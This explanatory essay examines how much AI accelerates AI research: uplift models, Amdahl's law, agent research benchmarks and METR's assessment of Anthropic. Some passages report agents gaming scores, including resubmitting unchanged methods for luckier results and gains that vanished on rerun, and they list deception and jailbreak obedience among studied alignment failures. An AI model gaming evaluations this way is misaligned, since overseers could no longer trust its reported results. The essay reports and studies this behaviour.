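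Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how much AI increases research output without relying on people's own estimates of their productivity. He started from Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per person and asked how much more research that implies. The increase in research should be less than eightfold, because coding is only part of a researcher's job.

His simplest model, which economists call Cobb–Douglas, multiplies two kinds of work together:

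research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β)

Here β (a different quantity from the β in the formula for loop strength) is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at 50%, roughly the median of what people he asked thought reasonable. If code rises eightfold and everything else stays the same, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83. Eightfold growth is three doublings, and each multiplies output by about 1.4.

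The estimated uplift depends heavily on the choice of β. If researchers used to spend only a third of their time coding, the same formula gives an uplift of exactly two, and any smaller share gives less.

The model also assumes a particular degree of substitution between coding and other work. The two might be more like left and right shoes, where extra code is almost useless without more of everything else. Or they might be more like butter and margarine, where one can largely replace the other. Kwa tests a range of possibilities using a number called the elasticity of substitution, or σ, which is low for shoes and high for butter. His surprising result is that uplift hardly changes:

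| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (the simple model) | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

In every row, researchers produce eight times as much code. If extra code is of little use by itself, they will spend less time coding and more on other work, so AI must have made each hour of coding enormously more productive. If code easily replaces other work, they will spend nearly all their time coding, and a much smaller speed-up per hour is enough.

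Some of this stability is luck. Near σ = 1, the correction to the simple answer is proportional to (ln M)²/2 − ln M, where M is the growth in code. This correction is zero when M is e², or about 7.4, and an eightfold increase is close to that.

Kwa assumes that AI helps only with code, which makes his estimate too low. If it made other work even 1.3 times as productive, the uplift would be 3.22. But he also assumes that a line of code in 2026 is worth as much as one in 2024, and that researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research. Either assumption could make the estimate too high.

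He tries to account for differences in the value of code by dividing it into low-stakes and high-stakes work and assuming AI speeds up the high-stakes work much less. This lowers the uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines of code to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Correcting for the middle of that range reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase to about 4.4-fold and the uplift to around two.

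Kwa doubts that wordier code explains most of the increase. Code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, to 5.8 times a quarter later, yet the newer models didn't seem much wordier than the ones they replaced. His central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone.

Others at METR disagree. Nate Rush, who worked on the 2025 trial, accepts that an uplift of two is plausible for a single researcher but thinks Kwa infers too much from one metric. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold than eightfold. With that figure, Kwa's simple formula gives an uplift of only 1.6. Kwa says that METR researchers do generate plenty of code they would never have written by hand, such as a program that draws a diagram of the tasks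 in a project.

Rush's caution seems justified, because the estimate of a twofold uplift depends on assumptions about the value of code that only Anthropic has the data to check. Kwa's method would be much more persuasive if the company published how its researchers divide their time and how much of the new code is still in use after a few months.

Kwa's figure also measures the uplift to researchers, not to the company's overall progress. Anthropic wrote in April that AI was well short of doubling the overall pace of its progress. Kwa thinks this can be true even if uplift is above two, because progress also depends on computing power. He estimates the speedup in overall progress by raising uplift to the power of 0.55. By this rule, an uplift of 2.83 makes progress 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace takes an uplift of about 3.5.

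By the same rule, the 12-fold uplift in the October polls would make progress almost four times as fast as without AI. METR estimated a speedup of about twofold, based on the growth in model capability. Part of the difference is because METR's baseline was a period when researchers already had some help from AI, but the gap is another reason not to take the polls literally.

### Amdahl's law and the review queue

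People can report huge gains on parts of their job while the whole goes only a little faster. Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, gives the size of the effect:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

In this formula, p is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, and s is how many times as fast that part becomes. Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI makes 80 days of that work ten times as fast. That work then takes eight days and the rest still takes 20, so the whole project finishes in 28 days, only about 3.6 times as fast as before.

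| Share of work that becomes 10 times faster | Length of a 100-day project | Overall speed-up | Speed-up if that share took no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 77 days | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 80% | 28 days | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 14.5 days | 6.9 | 20 |

The last 15 percentage points of automation nearly double the speed-up, because they remove most of the remaining slow work. In the 28-day project, the 20 days of work done without AI account for 71% of the time.

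The top row uses the share of work that Claude leads at Anthropic. If that were a share of working time, and Claude did it ten times as fast as people, the work as a whole would go only 1.3 times as fast. Collaborative work could matter more. If the 64% at AL3 also became twice as fast, the overall speed-up would be about 2.2. These speed-ups are invented, but they suggest that the share of work AI leads is a poor measure of the time it saves.

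The law also provides a check on the claim of 12-fold uplift. If the mix of work stays the same, a researcher would have to fit everything that used to take a 40-hour week, including reading, meetings and waiting for results, into three hours and 20 minutes. That may be possible for some engineers in some weeks, but it is hard to believe as an average.

If researchers spend half their time coding, Kwa calculates that making code instant would make them 2.83 times as fast, while Amdahl's law limits the gain to a doubling. That limit holds only if every project needs the same amounts of code and other work as before, which corresponds to a σ of zero in Kwa's model. When code takes little time to produce, a researcher may change how she works. Instead of spending a day deciding which of three designs is best, she can have an agent build all three and compare them.

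How much that helps depends on whether extra attempts can replace good judgement. A reader replying to Kwa on LessWrong wrote that people can now test more product ideas more quickly but find good ones about as often as before. If research is similar, much of the extra code adds little, and the limit from Amdahl's law is closer to the truth than Kwa's estimate. But if every piece of useful code needed a fixed amount of other work, the amount of code could at most have doubled. An eightfold rise means either researchers have found ways around that limit or much of the new code isn't useful.

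Code review is the clearest case of a new bottleneck. Before merging a change, engineers at Anthropic would have a colleague read it for mistakes. Agents made writing code much faster, and the company found that human review was now holding up the work. An engineer who used to spend five hours a week reading colleagues' code would need 40 hours to read eight times as much with the same care. Since Anthropic now merges eight times as much code, its engineers must be reading faster, reading less of the code, or leaving more checking to AI.

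Anthropic now has Claude check every proposed code change for bugs and security flaws before it can be merged. When the company ran this review on past changes, it found that Claude would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. People had missed those bugs, so Claude's review is a valuable addition to human review, but using it as a replacement would be much riskier because Claude would have missed the other two-thirds.

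Models that are better at reviewing may relieve this bottleneck, but choosing what to work on has already become another. Anthropic reports that its staff now come up with far more ideas, tools and projects than it has the capacity to pursue.

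## How to test whether AI agents can do research without people

Tests of agents working without help differ in how much people decide beforehand. In the simplest tests, researchers supply the problem, the starting code and the scoring method. In the hardest, they supply only a question, and the agent has to work out what evidence would answer it. Agents already beat people at many tasks with a fixed scoring method, but they did badly in the most careful test of open questions.

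### A fixed goal

Anthropic runs the same test each time it releases a model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

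Anthropic warns in a footnote that the multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so the result doesn't mean that Claude could make a frontier training run 52 times as fast. If a program spends 98 of every 100 seconds on a badly written step, an agent that makes this step almost instant will speed up the program about 50-fold, but only because nobody had fixed the step before. Engineers have probably removed most such waste from code that runs on tens of thousands of chips.

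The comparison between models is more informative than the comparison with people, because the models all started from the same code. The test shows that Claude is much faster than a person at this kind of work, but not how far a person would eventually get. Anthropic reports how long a person takes to reach a fourfold speed-up, but not what speed-up the same person would reach in a week.

### A given problem and a free choice of method

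Anthropic gave its agents more freedom in the April 2026 study of weak models supervising stronger ones. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another. They closed 97% of the performance gap, while two researchers closed 23%. If the weak supervisor scored 60 alone and the strong model scored 80 after training on correct answers, a method that scored 70 would close half the gap.

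The agents worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of computing power. The two researchers had about a week, or some 80 hours between them. Because the agents had roughly ten times as long, the result can't show that they were better researchers hour for hour. A laboratory may not care, since it can run many agents at once and $18,000 is a small sum to it. The poor transfer to production-scale models is the more serious weakness. When agents get a score after every attempt, they can find a method that suits one set of models and data without learning much about the general problem.

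*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) checked for transfer much more thoroughly. Its agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to fix ten alignment failures in small open models. The failures included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief) and obeying jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). Five agents worked on one failure at a time for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read a shared survey of the literature and the other agents' results, wrote up a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and received a score. The rules forbade the agents to copy answers from a stronger model or to train on the benchmarks' questions.

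Each method's score was the geometric mean of its gains on three to five benchmarks, which is zero if any one of them fails to improve, so a method had to help with all of them. Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on a benchmark they had hidden from the agents, and for all ten failures the top-scoring method beat the untrained model. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large. This is good evidence that the agents had changed the models' behaviour in general, although even the larger models were small by frontier standards.

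For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to contribute ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents' best method was chosen from roughly 150 attempts. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both preserved the model's general abilities and scored above zero, which a single round of feedback might have fixed. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

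A better-controlled comparison used 60 further runs. The agents started from a human idea in half of them and chose their own direction in the other half, and both groups did about equally well. A person's suggestion about where to start seems to add little when agents can try a hundred ideas and see how each one scores.

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to AI training its own successor. After Sonnet 5 had worked for about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated alignment audit. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. But Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the same audit, which covers only ten failures, so the two versions may differ by much more in ways the audit doesn't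 measure.

### Choosing the next experiment

Agents that receive a score after every attempt can make up for poor judgement by trying many things. To test their judgement more directly, Anthropic looked through sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers were investigating an open-ended problem with Claude, such as why a training run kept crashing. It found 129 moments when the researcher set off on a detour. It showed various models the session up to each of these moments and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then decided whether the model or the person had the better idea. It chose Claude Opus 4.5's idea 51% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

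Anthropic had picked these moments because the person's choice had gone wrong, so even an ordinary suggestion had a good chance of being better. It therefore ran the same test on 127 moments when the person had chosen well, and the models won only about 20% of the time. At rates of 64% and 20%, a model would win half the time overall only if the person's choice went wrong at about two-thirds of all moments. Anthropic doesn't say how often that happens, but two-thirds seems unlikely for a good researcher. The rise from 51% to 64% is an early sign of progress, though with a sample of 129, each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points.

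*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with 24 human experts on eight unpublished AI research problems. The model being tested described experiments in words, and a separate coding agent wrote the code, ran the experiments and reported the results. For each problem, the model had up to 40 hours on one chip to reach the best score it could. The experts, at least two per problem, worked with the same coding agent and limits. If the best expert reached a score after 20 hours of chip time and a model reached it after ten, the model's "compute multiplier" was two.

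Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The multiplier reflects how quickly a model reaches good answers, and for the leading models it has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of their final results, regardless of how long they took, has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no acceleration.

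Much of this skill depends on having a clear score. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four of the problems and told the models only that one existed. Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With four problems, the drop isn't statistically significant, and the experts could see the score, so they might also have done worse without it. But scientists often have to devise their own measure of progress, and the drop is consistent with agents finding that hard.

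They also had a model classify 540 of the final submissions to look for new ideas. None contained a component that was missing from the existing literature. The experts hadn't invented anything either. Of their submissions, 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined known components and 8% modified one. Problems this short may not require invention. The strongest experts had the useful habit of first measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and then ignoring any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, a leading model, lacked this habit and rarely repeated an experiment.

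Taste may mostly be the ability to predict how experiments will turn out, as Aschenbrenner's story about the intern suggested. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The models have closed about half the gap between the error from simply guessing the previous score and the error that random variation makes unavoidable. On the current trend, they would close 90% of the gap by October 2030. If taste is mostly prediction, it seems to be improving more slowly than the three-month doubling implies.

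People supplied all of these problems. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six models seven recent papers on language processing and asked them to propose and rank five small follow-up experiments for each paper. Separate agents then tried to run all 415 proposals. Three models acting as judges found 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of these also went beyond the paper in a way that few researchers would think of. A model's first choice was the judges' favourite more often than a random pick would have been, but Kanke couldn't show that it was better than the experiment the model had written down first.

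No people proposed experiments for comparison, and two of the six models tested also served as judges, so the results can't show how the agents compare with a good researcher. They do support Salvaggio's worry that many copies would overlook the same idea. For one paper, each of the four larger models proposed the same experiment first, whether it worked alone or as a team.

### An open question

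One way to test an agent's open-ended research is to submit its papers to a conference. Some agents' papers have been accepted, including one at a workshop in 2025. But a developer can submit many papers and mention only the one that was accepted. Reviewers are also inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees assess the same papers, the results implied that a second committee would reject about half of the papers the first had accepted.

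In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) devised "shadow evaluations". They gave an agent the central question of a good unpublished paper and asked the researchers who wrote the paper to grade the agent's work. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the question. The study used two papers. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how well developers can control them. The other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is given data unlike its training data. The agent, Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for running costs, a supply of chips and full access to the web for each question.

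The researchers scored the agents' papers two and one out of six, both clear rejections. The agents had done the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing machines and wrote code to reproduce every result. Their first hypotheses were also reasonable and resembled those the researchers had started with.

When those hypotheses ran into difficulty, the agents retreated to a less ambitious claim each time. Since they had tried their most ambitious ideas first, they ended up with their weakest. The agent working on the detector considered six approaches and dropped each of them within 14 hours, after quick tests on small or artificial data. It then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of this kind could work. Viet Nguyen, a co-author of the study, called this "a huge leap", since a few failed attempts don't show that every attempt must fail. A researcher might instead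 have built a stronger test of the best idea.

They also handled criticism badly. Both agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. In about 15 rounds, that copy never recommended acceptance, and the AI reviews raised many of the faults that the human graders later found most serious. But the reviews listed these faults alongside minor complaints, and the agents responded by adding caveats until the paper was honest but uninteresting. Neither agent started over, although both had time. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

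More time or money would probably not have helped, because the agents didn't use what they had. Kirgis and colleagues say the main problem was poor judgement and a lack of creative problem-solving, though some of their co-authors think the agents couldn't abandon their first interpretation of the evidence.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the question in their own way. The agents also had to produce a paper and couldn't report that they had failed instead. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and they released their logs and reviews so that others could check their interpretation. Most importantly, no person tried to answer either question in six days. The test shows that an agent couldn't do in that time what had taken a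 team of researchers months, but a person might have failed too.

In a repeat of the detector question, GPT-5.6 Sol did little better. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly. It did use data with real-world shifts, which the first agents had mostly avoided. Kirgis and colleagues plan a larger repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

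*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) also let agents choose the research question. Two AI reviewers read the five resulting papers. Gemini 4 Argon judged all five good enough for a workshop, while Muse Wonder, the stricter of the two, judged none suitable for a main conference. Both gave high marks for correctness and lower ones for novelty, which fits Kirgis and colleagues' account of competent engineering with little new in it. The marks may be generous, since the AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations were more lenient than the human graders.

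### What each improvement costs

An agent can do well in a short contest and still be poor value for a long project. METR's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only with a smaller budget.

METR (2026) estimated how much human work goes into progress on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. METR likes such contests because agents' contributions can be compared with human progress over time. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 steps. Two of the most active contributors told METR how long their work took, and their answers implied about 16 hours for each 1% speed-up, most of it spent on ideas that failed. At $150 an hour, this comes to roughly $2,500 per 1%, a figure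 METR considers highly uncertain.

The agents started from the record of March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR reran the final code. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports real gains of about 1% for GPT-5.5 and 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, with expenditure horizons of no more than $3,300. At the human rate, a 1.5% gain is worth about $3,750, much less than the $10,000 budget for each run.

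Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks a better set-up would make them much cheaper. But it doubts this would help the agents find a larger speed-up, because they ran out of good ideas before they ran out of money.

These gains are much smaller than the 52-fold speed-up on Anthropic's test, though both tasks involved speeding up training code. The models differed, but the starting point probably explains most of the gap, because people had already made the speedrun code more than 30 times as fast. The tasks in Jaffe and Sherburn's study were new, like Anthropic's, and Opus 5.5 beat the best experts on them at an average cost of $282 per run, compared with $9,123 for a person. METR's test also predates Opus 5.5 and other recent models, which might find larger gains.

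### Whether agents only take the easy gains

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, offer an explanation for this pattern. They compare an agent to a robot that picks apples quickly and cheaply but can't reach the top of the tree. A person is slower but can reach every apple. In slightly simpler notation than theirs, the share of apples left on the tree is:

apples left = h · e^(−aA − pP) + (1 − h) · e^(−pP)

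Here h is the share of apples within the robot's reach, A and P are the amounts spent on agents and people, and a and p are the rates at which each finds apples per dollar. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can pick.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the robot can reach 40% of the apples, that it finds those at ten times a person's rate per dollar, and that p is 1 per $10,000.

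| Budget | Picked by the agent alone | Picked by the person alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 25% | 10% |
| $5,000 | 40% | 39% |
| $10,000 | 40% | 63% |
| $20,000 | 40% | 86% |

The agent is far ahead at $1,000, but the person catches up at about $5,000, which is the agent's expenditure horizon. Running the agent a second time achieves almost nothing, because it has already taken every apple it can reach. The best split of a $10,000 budget is about $1,800 for the agent and the rest for the person. Together they pick 71% of the apples, compared with 63% for the person alone.

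In this model, each new generation of agents brings a single jump in progress, after which people advance at the same rate as before. Most other models of self-improvement predict that better AI makes research permanently faster. Jumps can still add up to self-sustaining improvement if each one extends the next generation's reach by enough. Cunningham and Shetty state this condition in terms of METR's time horizon. Each doubling of the horizon has to improve the agents' research enough to cause more than one doubling in the next generation. Whether this happens depends on how many undiscovered ideas lie just beyond the present agents' reach.

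Some good evidence suggests that agents' gains have been shallow. In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy left an agent to improve the training code of a small language model for two days. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together made training about 11% more efficient. Karpathy had missed these improvements himself and said they were real, but not groundbreaking research. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to reduce training time, AI systems contributed two changes that each cut the time by about 1%. But people invented a new training algorithm called Muon during the contest, which cut the time by 21% and has since helped to train much larger models.

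But many of the human records in that contest also came from borrowing known techniques. If most progress in AI is incremental, as Anthropic argues, most of the apples could be low ones. Agents are also reaching higher apples. Jaffe and Sherburn found that before GPT-5.6 Sol, no more than one in 30 of any model's submissions changed the structure of a known component. And as Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge, new models arrive so often that a series of jumps would look like smooth progress. The apple-picking model is a good reason not to extrapolate from an agent's first success on a problem, but it can't rule out self-sustaining improvement, because nobody knows how difficult the remaining ideas are to find.

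### Five questions for a new claim

In July 2026, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model, Luna, and had saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page document OpenAI published about the model's abilities and risks doesn't mention this. Five questions would help a reader to judge such a claim:

- Who chose the problem? If researchers decided what Luna needed and Sol adjusted the settings, the claim is about carrying out research. It would be much stronger if Sol had found the weakness and decided how to fix it.
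- Who scored the result? A benchmark catches only the faults its designers thought of. People can miss faults as well, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that people and agents may both overlook the same errors in work that is hard to check. *Into the Unknown* (2026) describes one safeguard, which is to have scientists judge AI follow-ups to their own papers without knowing which agent wrote them, and then compare their verdicts with the automated grades.
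- Did it transfer? The gain should hold on data the agent never saw and on larger models, and it should survive a second run. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had simply resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score.
- What did it cost? The total should include failed attempts, chips and people's time. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent carried out a ten-week study, but during active phases a person still spent one to two hours a day watching for failures.
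- What would a person have found? The person should have the same problem and budget, and the same chance to learn from results. Ideally they should also have AI to help them, as researchers at the laboratories do. Jaffe and Sherburn didn't let their experts use AI to design experiments or interpret results, and METR compared agents only with people's past work. METR thinks an experiment with AI-assisted people would be very informative, but difficult to organise.

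## How to detect faster progress and attribute it to AI

An agent can do well in tests but add little to a company's overall progress, or fail at open questions but still speed the company up a great deal if people handle those questions and agents do most of the other work. Finding the overall effect requires measuring how fast the company's models improve, comparing that with the past, and working out how much of the difference is due to AI. The most thorough attempt so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI.

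### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

The team held about 15 interviews and met often with two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring this kind of acceleration. According to the list of data that thezvi quotes, METR also received:

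- benchmark scores for models that Anthropic hadn't released
- the history of efficiency gains in pretraining and reinforcement learning
- figures for training compute, broken down by area
- headcount, and which staff had contributed which advances
- spending on AI agents, and internal documents on research that agents had done autonomously

The unreleased models matter because a public model shows what a laboratory could do some months earlier. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent unreleased models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October.

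In the summary that uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, METR explains that it had two reasons to expect little acceleration: improvements bring diminishing returns, and progress depends heavily on adding computing power. A company would therefore probably need an unusually large increase in its other inputs to speed up noticeably.

### The ratio of two slopes

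The published estimate is based on the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index. Each Anthropic model's score is plotted against its date, with one straight line fitted to the models before October 2025 and another to the models since. The second line's slope divided by the first's is 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, gives the recent slope on METR's chart as 29 points a year. Dividing by 1.9 gives an earlier slope of about 15 points a year, so Anthropic gained in 12 months what would have taken 23 months at the old rate. METR describes this as matching the progress between October 2023 and October 2025, in a sentence quoted by Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

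A confidence interval of this kind reflects how widely the scores scatter around the two lines. Its calculation assumes that October 2025 is the right place for the break, that these are the right models and that the index measures the right thing. METR's own range is wider than the interval: it thinks the increase is about twofold but would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

The date of the break can change the result even if the scores are perfect. Suppose a company's progress speeds up smoothly over three years, from 10 points a year to 30. An analyst who puts the break after one year gets a ratio of 1.75, and one who puts it after two and a half years gets 1.55. Neither ratio shows that the rate has tripled. If Anthropic's progress has been speeding up gradually, a ratio of two averages may understate how much it has sped up, and METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen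 further in recent months.

Epoch AI compares several descriptions of the same data. One is a single straight line, with no acceleration. Another allows one bend, placed by a statistical criterion and kept only if the better fit justifies the extra complexity. The rest include curves that steepen smoothly. This guards well against choosing a bend because it looks convincing on a chart, but with only a year of data after the bend, several descriptions may fit about equally well.

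The ratio also depends on the period before the break. If Anthropic's earlier rate had been 20 points a year instead of 15, the same recent progress would give a ratio of 1.45. METR acknowledges reasons to think growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow.

When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make 1.9 too high, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, which would make the comparison misleading. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's ways of analysing the benchmarks. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, says that almost all of the versions came out at around two, so the low end is unusual, but a sceptic can still find an analysis that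 shows hardly any acceleration.

### A steeper line or a single jump

Rodriguez considers the philosopher Toby Ord's objection the strongest. Claude Mythos Preview came from a much bigger training run than Anthropic's earlier models, and bigger runs tend to bring a one-off jump in ability. When Ord allows for such a jump in the line, he finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

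A one-time jump can look like a faster rate of progress. Suppose a company's models normally gain 15 points a year, and in one year a much larger model adds another 10. A line through that year's models would show progress at about 1.7 times the old rate. The next year, progress would return to 15 points, because the company can't make the same increase in model size every year.

Anthropic's figures partly fit this pattern. It reported that Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend, while Claude Opus 4.7, a later model from the smaller Opus line, scored only about one point above it. If research as a whole had sped up sharply by then, Opus 4.7 should have benefited too, unless the gains took longer to reach it.

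The best way to tell a one-time jump at Mythos from a change in the rate of progress is to check whether later models improve faster than the old rate. thezvi accepts that someone looking only at public models could defend the view that there was just a one-time jump, but he thinks the unreleased internal models rule it out.

They don't rule out a mixture. dprkay finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits METR's chart quite well. He also notes that two of the unreleased points, Model 2 and an early version of Model 3, have the same dates as public models, and he takes them to be different versions of the same underlying models. If he is right, the two points add little independent evidence, and the confidence interval may be too narrow.

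Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the test scores aren't the main reason for METR's conclusion, just the only part of the analysis that Anthropic left unredacted. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks Ord has refuted METR, but readers who accept it have to give more weight to redacted evidence than to the test scores they can see.

### Why Anthropic's own estimates were lower

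Anthropic had already published lower estimates in its system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. It estimated an acceleration of at least 1.5 in the card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's report, and 1.7 in the later card for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher than the one in the Haiku card because it includes newer models that Anthropic hadn't released.

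| Estimate | What it is based on | New rate compared with the old |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 system card | Anthropic's own analysis | At least 1.5 |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | Without the newest internal models | About 1.7 |
| METR, main estimate | With the newest internal models | 1.9 |
| METR, all developers | Other companies' models included | 1.4 |
| Ord, in Rodriguez | Allows for a jump at Mythos | About 1.4 |
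| dprkay | Allows for a jump at Mythos | 1.63 |
| METR, overall judgement | Benchmarks and unpublished evidence | About 2, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |

These seven estimates use overlapping data, so their agreement that progress has sped up is weaker evidence than seven independent measurements would be. They differ mainly on how much of the speedup is permanent.

Anthropic's August risk report is harder to reconcile with METR's finding. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic's position is that AI has made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. METR compares Anthropic's present rate of progress with its past rate. Both could be right, because progress can double even when AI causes only part of the increase.

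METR still thinks the public version of the risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL). Anthropic had said publicly that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. Rodriguez reports that METR got 1.97 when it analysed the company's private numbers, so the statement was correct, but readers could not have known how close the speedup was to two. Anthropic had also become less confident in its assessment, because its most concrete tests were becoming too easy to measure further gains.

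### What the index leaves out

Like Epoch's index, the AECI is based largely on tasks that are easy to score, so METR limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks". Naam's analysis of OpenAI's internal tasks suggests that progress on messier work may have sped up much less.

The index can also miss real gains. METR saw evidence that AECI growth has sometimes understated growth in AI's real-world effects. Rodriguez cites mathematics, where AI's benchmark scores haven't started rising much faster even as AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. Because this error concerns rare discoveries and the other concerns ordinary work, they don't cancel out.

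Narrow progress may still be enough for the feedback loop, so a doubling on the AECI is better evidence of how fast AI is developing than of when AI could do most other jobs.

### Why Epoch's public index stayed steady

The best score by any company's model on Epoch AI's public index rose at a roughly steady rate from late 2024 to September 2026. If Anthropic's rate of progress had doubled in late 2025, we might expect that score to have started rising faster as well.

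An acceleration at Anthropic needn't have shown up in the industry's best score if Anthropic was behind. Suppose the best score rises by 15 points a year, and another company starts 14 points behind but gains 29. That company draws level after a year, and until then the best score rises no faster than before. Epoch also can't see unreleased models, so it would miss any acceleration that hadn't yet reached the public.

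nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, compared the companies' separate trends in a comment written after METR's report. OpenAI's slope roughly doubled in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Anthropic's slope didn't change until late 2025, when it roughly doubled too. Both companies' trends were close to straight before and after their breaks, as far as the sparse data show. The industry's best score sped up only once because OpenAI set the pace after the first break, and Anthropic caught up after the second.

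This account removes the contradiction with Epoch's index, but it raises a problem for METR's explanation, because agents in 2024 were too weak to have caused OpenAI's acceleration. The usual explanation is that OpenAI had learned to use large-scale reinforcement learning to train models to reason. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's acceleration a year later couldn't have come from the same improvement in training.

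The objection is strong because it shows that a company's progress can double with hardly any help from AI. If it is right, the slope should rise only once, whereas a strong enough feedback loop would keep raising it. Now that Anthropic's models lead, Epoch's index should also become steeper if Anthropic keeps up its recent pace. A year of data isn't enough to distinguish these possibilities. METR had much more information about Anthropic's training than nostalgebraist did, but the public can't see how METR used it to answer this question.

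According to Rodriguez, the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced. His conclusion supports the claim that Anthropic sped up. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because public scores would look much the same whether agents or a new training method had caused the speedup.

### Ruling out training compute

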